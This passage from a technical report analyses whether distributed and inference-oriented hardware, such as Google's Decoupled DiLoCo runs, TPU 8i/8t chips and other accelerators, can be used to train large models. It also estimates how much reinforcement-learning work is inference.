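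The bandwidth figures that Google has publicised come from a simulation with a 5-billion-parameter model. They give the link speed at which chips would spend 95 per cent of their time computing:

| Data centres | Length of a step | Ordinary data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo, 16-bit | Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 s | 113 Gb/s | 1.9 Gb/s | 0.49 Gb/s |
| 2 | 5 s | 23 Gb/s | 0.39 Gb/s | 0.10 Gb/s |
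| 8 | 1 s | 198 Gb/s | 3.3 Gb/s | 0.84 Gb/s |
| 8 | 5 s | 40 Gb/s | 0.68 Gb/s | 0.17 Gb/s |

The headline comparison, 198 Gb/s against 0.84 Gb/s, includes a fourfold reduction from 4-bit compression. Without compression, the method still needs sixty times less bandwidth than data parallelism. Compressing to 4 bits raised the error of a 2-billion-parameter model by only 0.09 per cent, but compressing to 2 bits raised it by 32 per cent, so simple rounding probably can't reduce bandwidth much further.

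A frontier model would need more than 0.84 Gb/s, because the traffic grows with the number of parameters. In the trillion-parameter example, sending 1/24 of the model per step at 4 bits per number takes very roughly 100 Gb/s per site. That is more than most businesses buy, but a large data centre may well have it already.

Google also tested the method over real distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google's announcement (Douillard, 2026), reports that eight learners in four US regions trained a 12-billion-parameter model over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s. The run was about as fast as the same method inside one data centre, and more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation across the regions. Douillard, Rush and colleagues concede that the comparison with conventional synchronisation is somewhat contrived, since a company planning a large conventional run across sites would reserve more bandwidth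 for it.

Model quality barely changed. With 9 billion parameters and eight learners, the model averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks, compared with 67.8 for data parallelism, and 55.3 on image benchmarks, compared with 56.2. Mixture-of-experts models with up to 3.8 billion active parameters also performed about as well as with data parallelism.

### Machines that come and go

To test the effect of failures, the Google team simulated 1.2 million chips that each broke down once a year on average, so one failed about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the machines spent 88 per cent of their time on useful training. In a conventional run, the figure was 58 per cent if the run could drop the broken group and continue, and 27 per cent if it couldn't. Google's announcement gives only the 27 per cent figure, which makes the improvement look larger than it is against the better conventional system.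 At 150,000 chips the gap was much smaller, 98 per cent against 88 per cent.

An experiment that imitated a day-night cycle is more relevant to serving fleets. A 2-billion-parameter model always had at least four learners, with extra ones for half of the training work.

| Extra capacity while available | Training time, data parallelism | Training time, Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
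| +25% | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| +50% | 1.09 | 0.83 |
| +100% | 1.02 | 0.75 |
| +300% | 0.80 | 0.62 |

With data parallelism, borrowing a modest amount of capacity slowed the run, because the new machines had to load the current model and then take part in every all-reduce over slow links. The Decoupled DiLoCo times match, to within rounding, those calculated by assuming that borrowed machines contribute fully and that joining adds no overhead. A real fleet would probably do a little worse.

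Joining a run is likely to need more bandwidth with large models. A new learner has to copy the weights and the optimiser's running averages from another learner. Together these are about three times the size of the model, and the system allows only 24 steps for the transfer so that the copy doesn't become too old. In the trillion-parameter illustration, at 2 bytes per number, the learner would have to copy 6 terabytes in 66 seconds, which takes about 730 Gb/s. A site could therefore need seven times as much bandwidth to join the run as to take part in it. A longer limit would reduce the bandwidth needed to join, at some risk to the model's quality.

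Scattered fleets also tend to contain chips of different ages. One experiment combined two generations of TPU whose learners differed in speed by up to 18 per cent, then added another 10 per cent of random variation. Making every learner wait for the slowest left 16 per cent of the machine time idle. Without any waiting, the machines stayed busy, but the average score on image benchmarks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting briefly for slower learners recovered nearly all of that loss while keeping the machines fully busy.

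These methods replace only the all-reduce between sites, so each learner still needs enough well-connected chips to train a complete copy of the model. Unless the model is small, a region with forty servers on ordinary Ethernet is no more useful for Decoupled DiLoCo than for a conventional run.

### Runs over the internet, and Modal's idle GPUs

The largest training runs of this kind have come from smaller organisations that pool machines over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes these community projects from large cloud companies that combine their own data centres, and the two face quite different limits.

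Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) lists three of the largest decentralized pre-training runs up to December 2025: Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 (10 billion parameters), a Pluralis Research model (8 billion), and Nous Research's Consilience (40 billion). Each took between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations. xAI's Grok 4, Epoch's example of a frontier model, took about a thousand times as many.

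INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo with 100 inner steps and 8-bit compression. Its contributors alternated between about 38 minutes of training and 7 minutes of exchanging updates. Pluralis instead divided the model's layers between machines, so no participant needed room for a whole copy, and compressed the activations up to a hundredfold. That approach might suit small serving sites better than DiLoCo does, though Pluralis's model had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

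A newer project, Covenant-72B, was training a 72-billion-parameter model when Epoch wrote, and a paper about it followed in 2026. Assuming it used 2 trillion tokens, the 6 × N × D rule gives about 9 × 10²³ operations, still less than 1/500 of Grok 4's training compute.

Epoch believes that the techniques could support much larger runs and that the main obstacle for these projects is finding enough machines. A company with its own serving fleet doesn't have that problem. The thousandfold gap reflects the limited resources of volunteers and start-ups more than the limits of the method, but nobody in this group has tested the method near the frontier.

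The closest thing to a trial on a working commercial fleet comes from Modal, which rents out GPUs at very short notice from a pool spread over several clouds and regions. *Recycling the World Computer*, by Cowen, Mancuso and Mobin, describes two sources of idle capacity in that pool. Modal keeps some GPUs free on purpose to absorb sudden demand, and others sit partly empty while it moves customers off them before giving up the machines.

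They estimate that this leaves 300,000 GPU-hours a month on chips with at least 80 gigabytes of memory, equivalent to about 410 GPUs running continuously. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train V3, so Modal's spare capacity would take more than nine months to supply that much, even with no losses. A training job on the reserve machines must also be able to stop within tens or hundreds of milliseconds.

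Modal tried to train language models on this capacity with a fault-tolerant form of DiLoCo, but ran into two main problems. The cost of moving data out of the clouds rose sharply because the software did not account for where the machines were, and the open-source library for fault-tolerant training conflicted with the way Modal connects its machines. According to its slides, Modal then returned to inference and evolutionary algorithms. The slides rank distributed training last among uses for idle GPUs, well behind generating synthetic data and rollouts.

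A company that owns both the sites and the fibre between them would not pay such fees and could write its own software. So Modal's retreat isn't strong evidence that Google couldn't train across sites. It is better evidence that, for start-ups renting from several clouds, spare GPU-hours can look plentiful and still be nearly useless for training.

### Would it work at frontier scale?

Scattered serving fleets are best suited to training when a company has perhaps five to ten large sites, each with thousands of chips on a good internal network and links of a few hundred gigabits per second to the other sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model at night and leaves the run when users return in the morning. Google has tested every part of this on small models. As of July 2026, though, *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, 2026) still described the use of idle capacity across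 Google's network as research.

The quality results may well not hold for large models. Google's largest run with a stated amount of text trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²² operations. Grok 4 took more than 15,000 times as many, and frontier runs have kept growing.

The small experiments are encouraging because Decoupled DiLoCo improved relative to data parallelism as the amount of training text increased. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested this with a 2-billion-parameter model. On text benchmarks, Decoupled DiLoCo was 0.7 points behind data parallelism with 26 billion tokens, 0.3 points ahead with 260 billion and 0.4 points ahead with 1.3 trillion. They also cite *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), an earlier study of DiLoCo, as evidence of similarly predictable improvement as models grow.

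Epoch reads the same earlier study less favourably. It estimates that going from one node to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5, and a naive extrapolation to 10,000 nodes gives a factor of about six. In one test of Decoupled DiLoCo, the average score on image benchmarks fell from 37.6 with eight learners to 33.6 with sixteen. Douillard, Rush and colleagues report that a variant of the method in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) did worse than data parallelism from pre-training onwards.

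Benchmark averages are a fairly imprecise way to settle this. In Google's experiment, five times as much text raised the text score by only 2.7 points at the upper end, so a 1.5-fold loss of compute would lower the score by roughly 0.7 points. In another experiment, simulated hardware failures alone moved the conventional baseline by 0.4 points. The results make a 1.5-fold penalty with eight learners look unlikely for well-trained models, but a penalty of 10 or 20 per cent could easily go undetected.

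Even with the pessimistic 1.5-fold penalty, eight equal sites would do the work of a bit more than five, which is worthwhile when the machines would otherwise sit idle at night. That penalty is tolerable because a developer can plan for it. It would be much worse if training became unstable at an untried scale, as it did for the 1.5-billion-parameter model without fragments, and the developer found out several weeks into a run that had taken over most of the fleet.

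## Inference-specialised chips and whether they can train

The calculations for networks and sites depend on each chip being able to run a backward pass at a reasonable speed. It is safe to assume this of Nvidia's ordinary data-centre GPUs and most of Google's TPUs. But several companies now design accelerators mainly for inference, and these can leave out features that training needs.

### What training needs from a chip

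The most obvious requirement is memory. The 16 bytes per parameter mentioned earlier consist of:

- 2 bytes for the weight itself, as a 16-bit number;
- 2 bytes for its gradient;
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight;
- 8 bytes for two running averages that the optimiser keeps, one of past gradients and one of their squares.

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters therefore takes 16 terabytes of memory, not counting the memory needed to process text. Serving the same model takes 2 terabytes with 16-bit weights, or half a terabyte with 4-bit weights.

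Training also has to store activations, because the backward pass uses them again. In serving, a chip can discard a layer's activations, apart from the key-value cache, as soon as the next layer has used them. If the trillion-parameter model has 61 layers as wide as those of DeepSeek-V3, saving only the input to each layer takes about 0.87 megabytes per token. Each copy of the model in the earlier illustration processes 3.75 million tokens per step, so the saved inputs take up 3.3 terabytes if all the tokens go through at once. The chips then recompute the other activations during the backward pass, which increases the total arithmetic by up to a third. Saving all the activations would take very roughly 17 times as much memory, or 56 terabytes.

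Training also needs number formats with enough range and precision. The usual 4-bit format, FP4, has only 15 distinct values, from −6 to 6, and chips extend its range by giving each small block of numbers a shared scale factor. This often works well for serving, because the weights are fixed and the developer can check the compressed model before releasing it. Gradients are harder to compress because they vary over many orders of magnitude, and the small ones may round to zero.

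Weight updates have a similar problem. Just above 1, values in the 16-bit format that most developers use for training are 1/128 apart. Adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 therefore leaves it at 1, even after a thousand additions. The 4-byte copy prevents this by accumulating the small changes. According to StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*, training still requires that copy even when a chip does most of its multiplications in 4 bits.

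Fast links matter too, as explained earlier, and a chip designed to serve small models alone may have none.

Finally, training needs software that serving doesn't. A serving program contains only the forward pass, while training also requires a backward version of every operation, an optimiser, and a compiler that can fit all of this onto the chip. A company that sells its chips only for inference has little reason to write any of this, and a customer can't easily do so without the company's help.

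### Google's two chips

Google's eighth-generation TPU is the best-documented case of a company splitting one product line in two. Gupta and Mugazambi list most of the figures below. A petaFLOPS is a quadrillion operations per second.

| | TPU 8t (training) | TPU 8i (serving) |
|---|---|---|
| HBM per chip | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 6,528 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s |
| On-chip memory | 128 MB | 384 MB |
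| Peak FP4 rate | 12.6 petaFLOPS | 10.1 petaFLOPS |
| Links within the pod, per chip | 19.2 Tb/s | 19.2 Tb/s |
| Pod network | 3D torus | Boardfly |
| Chips per pod | 9,600 | 1,152, up to 1,024 active |
| HBM per pod | about 2,070 TB | about 295 TB |

Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, writes rather vaguely in the announcement *Our eighth generation TPUs* that "both chips can run various workloads" but that specialisation makes them more efficient. Gupta and Mugazambi go further and write that both systems support the full AI lifecycle, though neither document claims that anyone has pre-trained a large model on the 8i.

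Memory is not the obstacle. The trillion-parameter model's 16 terabytes of training state fit on 56 of the serving chips, compared with 75 of the training chips. A pod of 8i chips could hold that state and all 56 terabytes of activations in a quarter of its memory.

ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Google's inference chip has eight stacks of memory, while its smaller training chip has six. Training needs much more memory in total, but it spreads its data over thousands of chips that it needs anyway for the arithmetic, so each chip can have less, whereas decode reads a lot of memory for every operation.

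### Arithmetic in the formats that training uses

The 8i's peak FP4 rate is 80 per cent of the 8t's, but training runs still do much of their work in 8 or 16 bits. XPU.pub's *Google TPUv8* notes that Google has withheld the training chip's rates for those formats. Gupta and Mugazambi write that 4-bit arithmetic doubles the 8t's throughput, which implies about 6.3 petaFLOPS at 8 bits.

Published speeds for the 8i conflict. XPU.pub infers about 10 petaFLOPS at 8 bits from Google's figure for a whole pod, but Gupta and Mugazambi give almost the same number as the 4-bit rate. The 8i may run no faster at 4 bits than at 8, as was true of the previous TPU, Ironwood, in which case it would be faster than the 8t at 8 bits. Or one of the labels may be wrong, and the 8i reaches about 5 petaFLOPS at 8 bits, again 80 per cent of the 8t's rate. StorageReview's statement that both chips support FP4 natively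 supports the lower figure. Either way, the 8i can do a respectable amount of arithmetic for training.

The 8i lacks SparseCores, the small processors for irregular memory access found in earlier TPUs and the 8t. They were designed for recommendation models, but according to StorageReview they also sort tokens and send them to the right experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Google replaced them on the 8i with an engine that speeds up the small, frequent exchanges between chips during decode. In training, the 8i's main processors would presumably have to do the sorting. Google hasn't published a figure for the effect on performance.

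The 8i also splits its arithmetic between two processing cores, while the 8t has a single large core. StorageReview explains that a single large core tends to stall in the gaps between small batches, while two smaller ones can work around them. Training has large batches and few such gaps, so it gains little from the change, but it probably doesn't lose much.

### A different shape of pod

In a 3D torus, each chip links to six neighbours, and every row of chips forms a ring. This suits the ring all-reduce, in which chips send only to a neighbour. StorageReview describes how a developer can place data parallelism along one axis, tensor parallelism along another and pipeline parallelism along the third.

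In a torus, messages between chips that are not neighbours have to pass through other chips, which adds delay. Gupta and Mugazambi calculate that in an 8 × 8 × 16 torus of 1,024 chips, a message to the furthest chip takes 16 hops, because it travels halfway round the ring in each dimension (4 + 4 + 8). Boardfly cuts this to seven. It joins four chips on a board, eight boards in a group and 36 groups in a pod, with a direct path between any two groups. The shorter paths let a token reach an expert anywhere in the pod with little delay, which matters when a user is waiting for each word.

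StorageReview judges that Boardfly gives up some all-reduce bandwidth in exchange. Google hasn't said how much, but its description allows a rough estimate. Each board has 16 external links and uses 11 within its group, which leaves five per board, or 40 for the group's 32 chips. If a chip's bandwidth is spread evenly over its links, very roughly 2 Tb/s per chip can leave the group in each direction. This is much less than the chip's total bandwidth but about five times what each 8t has on the network between pods. An all-reduce can also sum the gradients inside each group first, so much less data has to leave it.

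The new network shape might even help train mixture-of-experts models. Expert traffic between servers was DeepSeek's main difficulty when it trained V3, and Google designed Boardfly to carry this traffic. The benefit would be smaller in training than in inference, because training messages are large and bandwidth matters more than the number of hops.

ServeTheHome adds that the 8i supports several topologies, including Boardfly. If a torus is among the others, an owner could recover some of the lost bandwidth, though changing the copper cables inside each group would be harder than reconfiguring the optical switches between groups.

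### The network between pods

A pod of 1,024 chips is large for serving, but a frontier training run would need dozens of such pods. The network between the pods is therefore the most important unknown.

Google's new Virgo network connects pods of 8t chips at about 400 Gb/s per chip, four times the previous generation's bandwidth. It is unclear whether 8i pods connect to it. StorageReview writes that Virgo connects both chip families, while XPU.pub describes it as the training network. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026), in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric*, call Virgo suitable for both distributed training and serving, and the foundation of Google's next accelerators, but every per-chip figure they give is for the 8t. Serving alone would hardly justify that much bandwidth, and Vahdat writes that Google derived it from the needs of trillion-parameter training.

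The trillion-parameter example shows how much this matters. Suppose 16 pods of 1,024 active 8i chips each train one copy of the model, and each chip achieves 40 per cent of 5 petaFLOPS. These chips are five times as fast as those in the earlier version of the example, so the arithmetic for a step takes 0.55 seconds instead of 2.75, but the gradients are the same size.

| Link per chip between pods | Sending time per step | Speed with no overlap | Speed with full overlap |
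|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 0.07 s | 88% | 100% |
| 100 Gb/s | 0.3 s | 65% | 100% |
| 10 Gb/s | 2.9 s | 16% | 19% |

At 100 Gb/s, the speed of the previous generation's network, the all-reduce reduces a run's speed by at most about a third. At 10 Gb/s, the run is close to useless, far worse than with the slower chips in the earlier example.

A fleet of 8i chips with a reasonable network might train at half to four-fifths of the speed of the same number of 8t chips, based on the first two rows and the 8i's lower arithmetic rate. This estimate comes from peak rates, and real losses could be larger. Google has published no measurement of the 8i in training.

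Software should be the smallest difficulty. Vahdat lists MaxText among the frameworks that both chips support, and Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes MaxText as a ready-made blueprint for pre-training language models. Gupta and Mugazambi write that Google's compiler automatically adapts existing code to Boardfly. But the code may not run fast. ServeTheHome reports that the best performance on either chip requires hand-written routines, and engineers have little reason to write training routines for a serving chip until someone wants to train on it.

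A company still wouldn't buy 8i chips for pre-training, since it would pay for a third more memory and get less arithmetic. But training on them could make sense if the company already owns them and they sit idle at night. Google markets the 8i for reinforcement learning as well as inference.

### The same silicon in different systems

In November 2026 Google complicated the division by announcing two more products (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). The 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package, giving it twice the on-chip memory, memory bandwidth and arithmetic rate of a single 8i, with the arithmetic rate reaching about 20 petaFLOPS at 4 bits. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, Google has not disclosed its memory capacity or network specifications. If the package has the same external links as a single 8i, it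 will have half as much network bandwidth per unit of arithmetic, which would make it worse for training.

The 8tx contains the same silicon as the 8t, but Google connects it with Boardfly, pairs it with a different host processor and sells it for confidential inference, mainly to governments and regulated companies. Kumari reports in *Google expands 8th Gen Tensor series with agents workload-focused AI chips* that customers can also use it to fine-tune models, distil large models into smaller ones and run reinforcement learning, without moving private data to another cluster. Google Cloud describes the 8tx as "great for small-scale training".

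The same chip is for large-scale training in one system and small-scale training in another. Google hasn't explained the difference or said how many 8tx chips a pod holds, and its intended customers for the 8tx may not want to train large models. Still, the difference suggests that the surrounding system limits a chip's use in training at least as much as the silicon does. An inventory that counted every 8t die as large-scale training capacity would misclassify the 8tx.

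Google has a commercial reason to work this way. In its announcement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Challenges Nvidia With Two New Specialised TPU Systems* (2026), Google says that a new chip takes several years to design, while the arrangement of computing, networking and storage around it can be adapted to customers' needs much faster. More of the specialisation may therefore come from networks and packaging. An owner could in principle change the network later, unlike the silicon, though rewiring a running data centre would bring the usual delays.

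### From general-purpose chips to serving-only ones

Other companies' chips range from fully general to almost useless for pre-training. A simple first test is to count how many chips it takes to hold the 16 terabytes.

| Part | Memory per chip | Chips for 16 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin GPU | 288 GB | 56 |
| Google TPU 8i | 288 GB | 56 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 216 GB | 75 |
| AWS Trainium3 | 144 GB | 112 |
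| Nvidia Rubin CPX | 128 GB | 125 |
| Nvidia H20 | 96 GB | 167 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB, on-chip | 364 |
| Nvidia Groq 3 | 0.5 GB, on-chip | 32,000 |
| Groq's first LPU | 0.23 GB, on-chip | about 70,000 |

Nvidia's main GPUs are among the least specialised chips. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has 20.7 terabytes of HBM, just enough for the trillion-parameter model's training state with a little left for activations. But Nvidia tunes even these chips for serving. It rates Rubin at 50 petaFLOPS in FP4 for inference but 35 for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*. Its previous chip, Blackwell Ultra, had 50% more 4-bit throughput than the original Blackwell but no more 8-bit or 16-bit throughput. A fleet's headline FP4 figure can therefore grow much faster than its training capacity.

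AWS, Amazon's cloud company, has moved in the opposite direction from Google. It used to sell a separate inference chip, Inferentia, and now offers its Trainium chips for both training and inference. Trainium3 systems have 144 chips and 20.7 terabytes of memory in total, and the AI developer Anthropic has used the previous generation to train and serve Claude. AWS is an exception to ServeTheHome's remark that large cloud companies other than Google develop only inference chips and buy general ones for training.

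Microsoft's Maia 200, introduced in January 2026 as an inference accelerator, looks similar to the TPU 8i on paper. It has over 10 petaFLOPS at 4 bits and about 5 at 8 bits, and Microsoft can join 6,144 of the chips in one cluster. But at 16 bits the rate drops to about 1.3 petaFLOPS, a quarter of the 8-bit rate instead of the usual half. The chip would still work for a training run that can do nearly all its multiplications in 8 bits, but it would be of very little use to a developer who needs 16 bits for stability.

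Meta began its MTIA line with chips that run recommendation models. In March 2026 it described the MTIA 300, a chip for training those models, and three successors meant mainly for generative inference. A chip that trains recommendation models has all the hardware for a backward pass, but these models consist mostly of huge lookup tables, so training them successfully is only weak evidence that the chip could pre-train a large language model.

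Nvidia's H20 can train models, but slowly. Nvidia made it for China under American export rules that limited arithmetic speed. It has more memory than the 80-gigabyte H100 and reads it faster, at 4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35. It has the same fast links to other GPUs and runs the same software. But it does 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, compared with the H100's 989 trillion. This barely slows decode, which is limited by memory bandwidth, but pre-training takes nearly seven times as long.

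DeepSeek-V3 took about 57 days to train on 2,048 H800s and would take more than a year on the same number of H20s. The actual time might be a little shorter, because the network would have far more time to send data while the slower chips computed. For the same reason, a fleet of H20s could use a weaker network, but it would need about seven times as many machines to finish in the same time as the H800s.

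Nvidia's Rubin CPX, announced in September 2025, is designed for prefill. Like pre-training, prefill is mostly limited by arithmetic, so the chip has high arithmetic throughput, at 30 petaFLOPS in FP4. Nvidia saved money by using slower, cheaper memory than HBM and leaving out the fast links that join its other GPUs. A group of CPX chips would have the arithmetic throughput and software for training, but without those links it would struggle with tensor and expert parallelism.

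Other companies drop external memory and hold the model's weights on the chip, which lets them read weights far faster than any HBM chip can. Groq, a chip start-up, took this the furthest. Its first chip has 230 megabytes of memory, so holding the trillion-parameter model's 16 terabytes of training state would take about 70,000 chips. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025, and the resulting Groq 3 chip has about 500 megabytes. With 256 chips in each rack, called an LPX, the training state would fill 125 racks, while serving the model with 8-bit weights would take eight. Because of this memory limit and the lack of a ready training framework, the chips can't in practice pre-train a large model.

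The same division is misleading for Cerebras, whose wafer-sized processor has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. It implies that a run would need 364 wafers, but Cerebras machines, which were first sold for training, don't keep the training state on the wafer. A separate memory system stores the weights and the optimiser's averages and sends the weights to the wafer one layer at a time, and the wafer returns the gradients. Whether a given Cerebras installation can train therefore depends largely on whether the buyer also bought the external memory, and a customer who only wants fast answers has no reason to buy it.

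### Large models trained on chips sold for inference

The clearest example of an inference chip that can also train is Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood. When Google announced it in April 2025, ITPro's *Google Cloud announces major computing boost with Ironwood chip, new hypercomputer upgrades* described it as a chip intended for inference. Tom's Hardware's *Google deploys new Axion CPUs and seventh-gen Ironwood TPU* reports that by November Google was also renting it out for training, and that the software company Lightricks had started using it to train and serve a video model, LTX-2. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic committed to over a million TPUs of this generation and uses them mainly for training.

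Ironwood's label as an inference chip was misleading. It came in pods of up to 9,216 chips on a 3D torus, and the hardware was suitable for training from the start. Google emphasised inference because demand for it was growing. Ironwood is therefore good evidence against trusting product labels, but much weaker evidence about whether the 8i can train, because the 8i's pods and network really are different. SemiAnalysis doesn't say which of Anthropic's models, if any, were trained from beginning to end on Ironwood.

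An older TPU better shows what smaller pods can do. Trillium, the sixth generation, has only 256 chips per pod, and Google Cloud documents it for training, fine-tuning and serving. With 32 gigabytes per chip, a pod holds 8.2 terabytes, half of what the trillion-parameter model needs and about one thirty-sixth of an 8i pod's memory. Yet Google said in December 2024 that it had used Trillium to train Gemini 2.0, then its most capable model. It connected more than 100,000 of the chips through its general data-centre network, with roughly 130 Gb/s per chip between the network's two halves. Trillium's pods used a torus layout and its arithmetic was about five times slower than the lower estimate for the 8i, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a serving pod of 1,024 chips is hardly too small for training if a decent network connects it to other pods.

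The evidence on the H20 is less direct. In March 2025 the Chinese company Ant Group reported that it had trained a 290-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on several kinds of unnamed accelerator. One had 96 gigabytes of memory and a rate of 147 trillion operations per second, almost exactly the H20's figures. No company appears to have publicly reported comparable training on a chip such as Groq's.

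### How much of the serving fleet is specialised

Companies don't publish the share of their serving capacity that runs on inference-specialised chips, and any estimate depends on which chips count. If "specialised" means that a chip cannot practically pre-train a large model, only chips built around on-chip memory and Cerebras machines without external memory clearly qualify. These almost certainly make up a small part of today's serving capacity, probably a few per cent.

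OpenAI's plans are the best indication of where this is heading. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the company was looking for faster inference hardware to cover about 10 per cent of its future inference needs. A month earlier, OpenAI had agreed to take 750 megawatts of capacity from Cerebras by 2028. If the Cerebras capacity supplied the full 10 per cent, OpenAI's serving fleet would be about 7.5 gigawatts. That is large but not absurd given the company's own plans, so the two reports are at least compatible. One developer's target isn't an industry average, though, and OpenAI has more use for such chips than most companies because it sells fast coding assistants.

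A wider definition would include chips that could train, but much less efficiently, such as the 8i, Maia 200 and H20. Their share may soon be much larger, especially at Google, which can build as many of its own serving chips as it likes. But in mid-November 2026 Google Cloud still listed all four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon", and the TPUs that customers could rent, Ironwood and Trillium, are suitable for training. A reasonable guess is that chips designed mainly for inference make up 10 to 20 per cent of large developers' serving capacity now and could reach a third or more within a few years. The estimate of current share could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

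The share is probably rising on either definition. Google split its chip line in 2026, Nvidia added a separate chip for decoding, and Microsoft and Meta are deploying more of their own inference chips. AWS is the main exception. Growth in serving also favours specialisation, because a company with a few very large, steady workloads can keep dedicated chips busy.

Even so, specialised chips reduce the training reserve by less than their share of the fleet suggests. Suppose a developer has 100,000 serving chips, 10,000 of which can only serve, and wants 40,000 for training overnight. It can keep the serving-only chips serving users and take all 40,000 from the other 90,000. The restriction matters only if the developer wants more than 90 per cent of the fleet for training, which would mean turning away most of its users.

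This works less well when the two kinds of chip depend on each other. Nvidia's LPX racks only handle decoding, so they need separate GPUs to process the prompts. If a developer moves too many of those GPUs to training, the LPX racks will be idle.

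## Reinforcement learning as a use for serving hardware

A chip that is useless for pre-training may still be useful for reinforcement learning, because much of reinforcement learning is ordinary inference and it depends far less on the network than pre-training does. Developers have already released models trained with rollouts from shared or distant machines, so there is better evidence for using serving hardware for reinforcement learning than for pre-training.

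### One cycle

Suppose a developer wants a model to become better at fixing software bugs. One cycle of reinforcement learning has four steps.

1. The model attempts each bug in a batch several times. These attempts are the rollouts. An attempt may have many turns, in which the model writes a command, a sandbox (an isolated computer) runs it, and the model reads the result before continuing.
2. A program tests each attempt and scores it, say 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Another model may do the scoring if the task has no clear answer.
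3. The training software updates the weights.
4. The developer copies the new weights to the machines that generate rollouts. This is weight synchronisation.

Many systems use a method called GRPO for the update. It compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

advantage = (score − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores.

If two of eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The update makes tokens from successful attempts more likely and tokens from failed ones less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that task.

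Generating rollouts is inference, with the same prefill and decode steps as serving. Scoring is also inference if a model does it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on a successor to V3, describes a related method in which more than ten specialised teacher models assess text written by a student model. The teachers run only forward passes, much like prefill. Only the update needs a backward pass and an all-reduce.

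### How much of the cycle is inference

Generating a token takes 2 operations per active parameter and learning from it takes 6, so updates account for three-quarters of the arithmetic. Chip time is a different matter. Suppose, for illustration, that generation runs at 5 per cent utilisation and updates at 40 per cent:

- generation takes 2 / 0.05 = 40 units of chip time;
- the update takes 6 / 0.40 = 15 units.

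Generation then takes 40 of 55 units, or 73 per cent. If the developer moved all rollouts to other machines, the original cluster would have only 15 units of work left and could run cycles up to 3.7 times as fast, with updates setting the limit. At that speed, each training chip can process the rollouts from about 2.7 equivalent chips elsewhere. The result depends heavily on utilisation. If generation reached 15 per cent utilisation, its share would fall to 47 per cent and the maximum speed-up to 1.9 times.

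Most measurements are close to the first figure or above it. *RLBoost* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3 models on mathematics with both jobs on the same H100s, and rollouts took up to 73 per cent of the time. It cites another system in which generation took up to 90 per cent. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured over 70 per cent on 16 H800s, using a simple grid game and text-based household tasks.

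For software engineering, *PEARL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that rollouts took 81.8 per cent of the time, even though they had four times as many GPUs as updates. Rollouts therefore used about 95 per cent of the GPU-hours, though this includes time GPUs spent waiting for tools or for the last few attempts to finish.

Developers also generate rollouts they never train on. The DAPO method keeps generating rollouts until it has enough tasks with mixed results, because tasks the model always passes or always fails are of no use. In one of Gao and colleagues' runs, the number of attempts reached 5.7 times the intended batch. If a developer generated three tokens for every one it trained on, generation would take 89 per cent of chip time in the illustration.

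The speed-up approaches its maximum only if rollouts run faster as machines are added. For a 14-billion-parameter model on eight reserved H100s, Wu and colleagues found that adding one machine with two H100s raised throughput by 37 per cent. Adding six such machines raised it to about 2.2 times the original, after which the update limited throughput. The eight training GPUs could therefore use twelve more for rollouts, a ratio of 1.5 rather than 2.7.

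Zhu and colleagues found much weaker scaling. Increasing the number of rollout GPUs from 16 to 24 cut rollout time by only 10.3 per cent, and increasing it to 32 cut a further 8.9 per cent of the original time. Each worker still had to read all the model's weights, but used them for fewer attempts. The researchers estimate that even with unlimited GPUs, rollouts would take 216 seconds, compared with 164 for the update.

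Gao and colleagues gained more from their extra machines, with sixteen serving GPUs cutting rollout time by a factor of 1.69. They attribute this partly to the large amount of prefill in multi-turn tasks, since prefill is limited by arithmetic and so benefits more from extra chips. Prefill can't be the whole explanation, because in an interval that Zhu and colleagues examined, it covered 97 per cent of the tokens but only 26 per cent of the time. Larger batches probably also helped. A frontier run with many thousands of attempts per update should have more work to spread out than either experiment did.

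### Sending weights instead of gradients

Machines that generate rollouts don't need to communicate with one another during an attempt, unless the model spans several machines. They need the latest weights and send back text, so distance is much less of a problem than in pre-training.

A trillion parameters at 8 bits each take up 1 terabyte. Sending them over a 100 Gb/s link takes 80 seconds, and the developer has to do this at most once per update. If an update came every ten minutes, the link would be busy 13 per cent of the time. But in the pre-training illustration, each site had to send 3.5 terabytes every 2.75 seconds. The return traffic is much smaller. Wu and colleagues used 1,024 attempts per update with up to 14,000 tokens each, which is at most 57 megabytes at 4 bytes per token.

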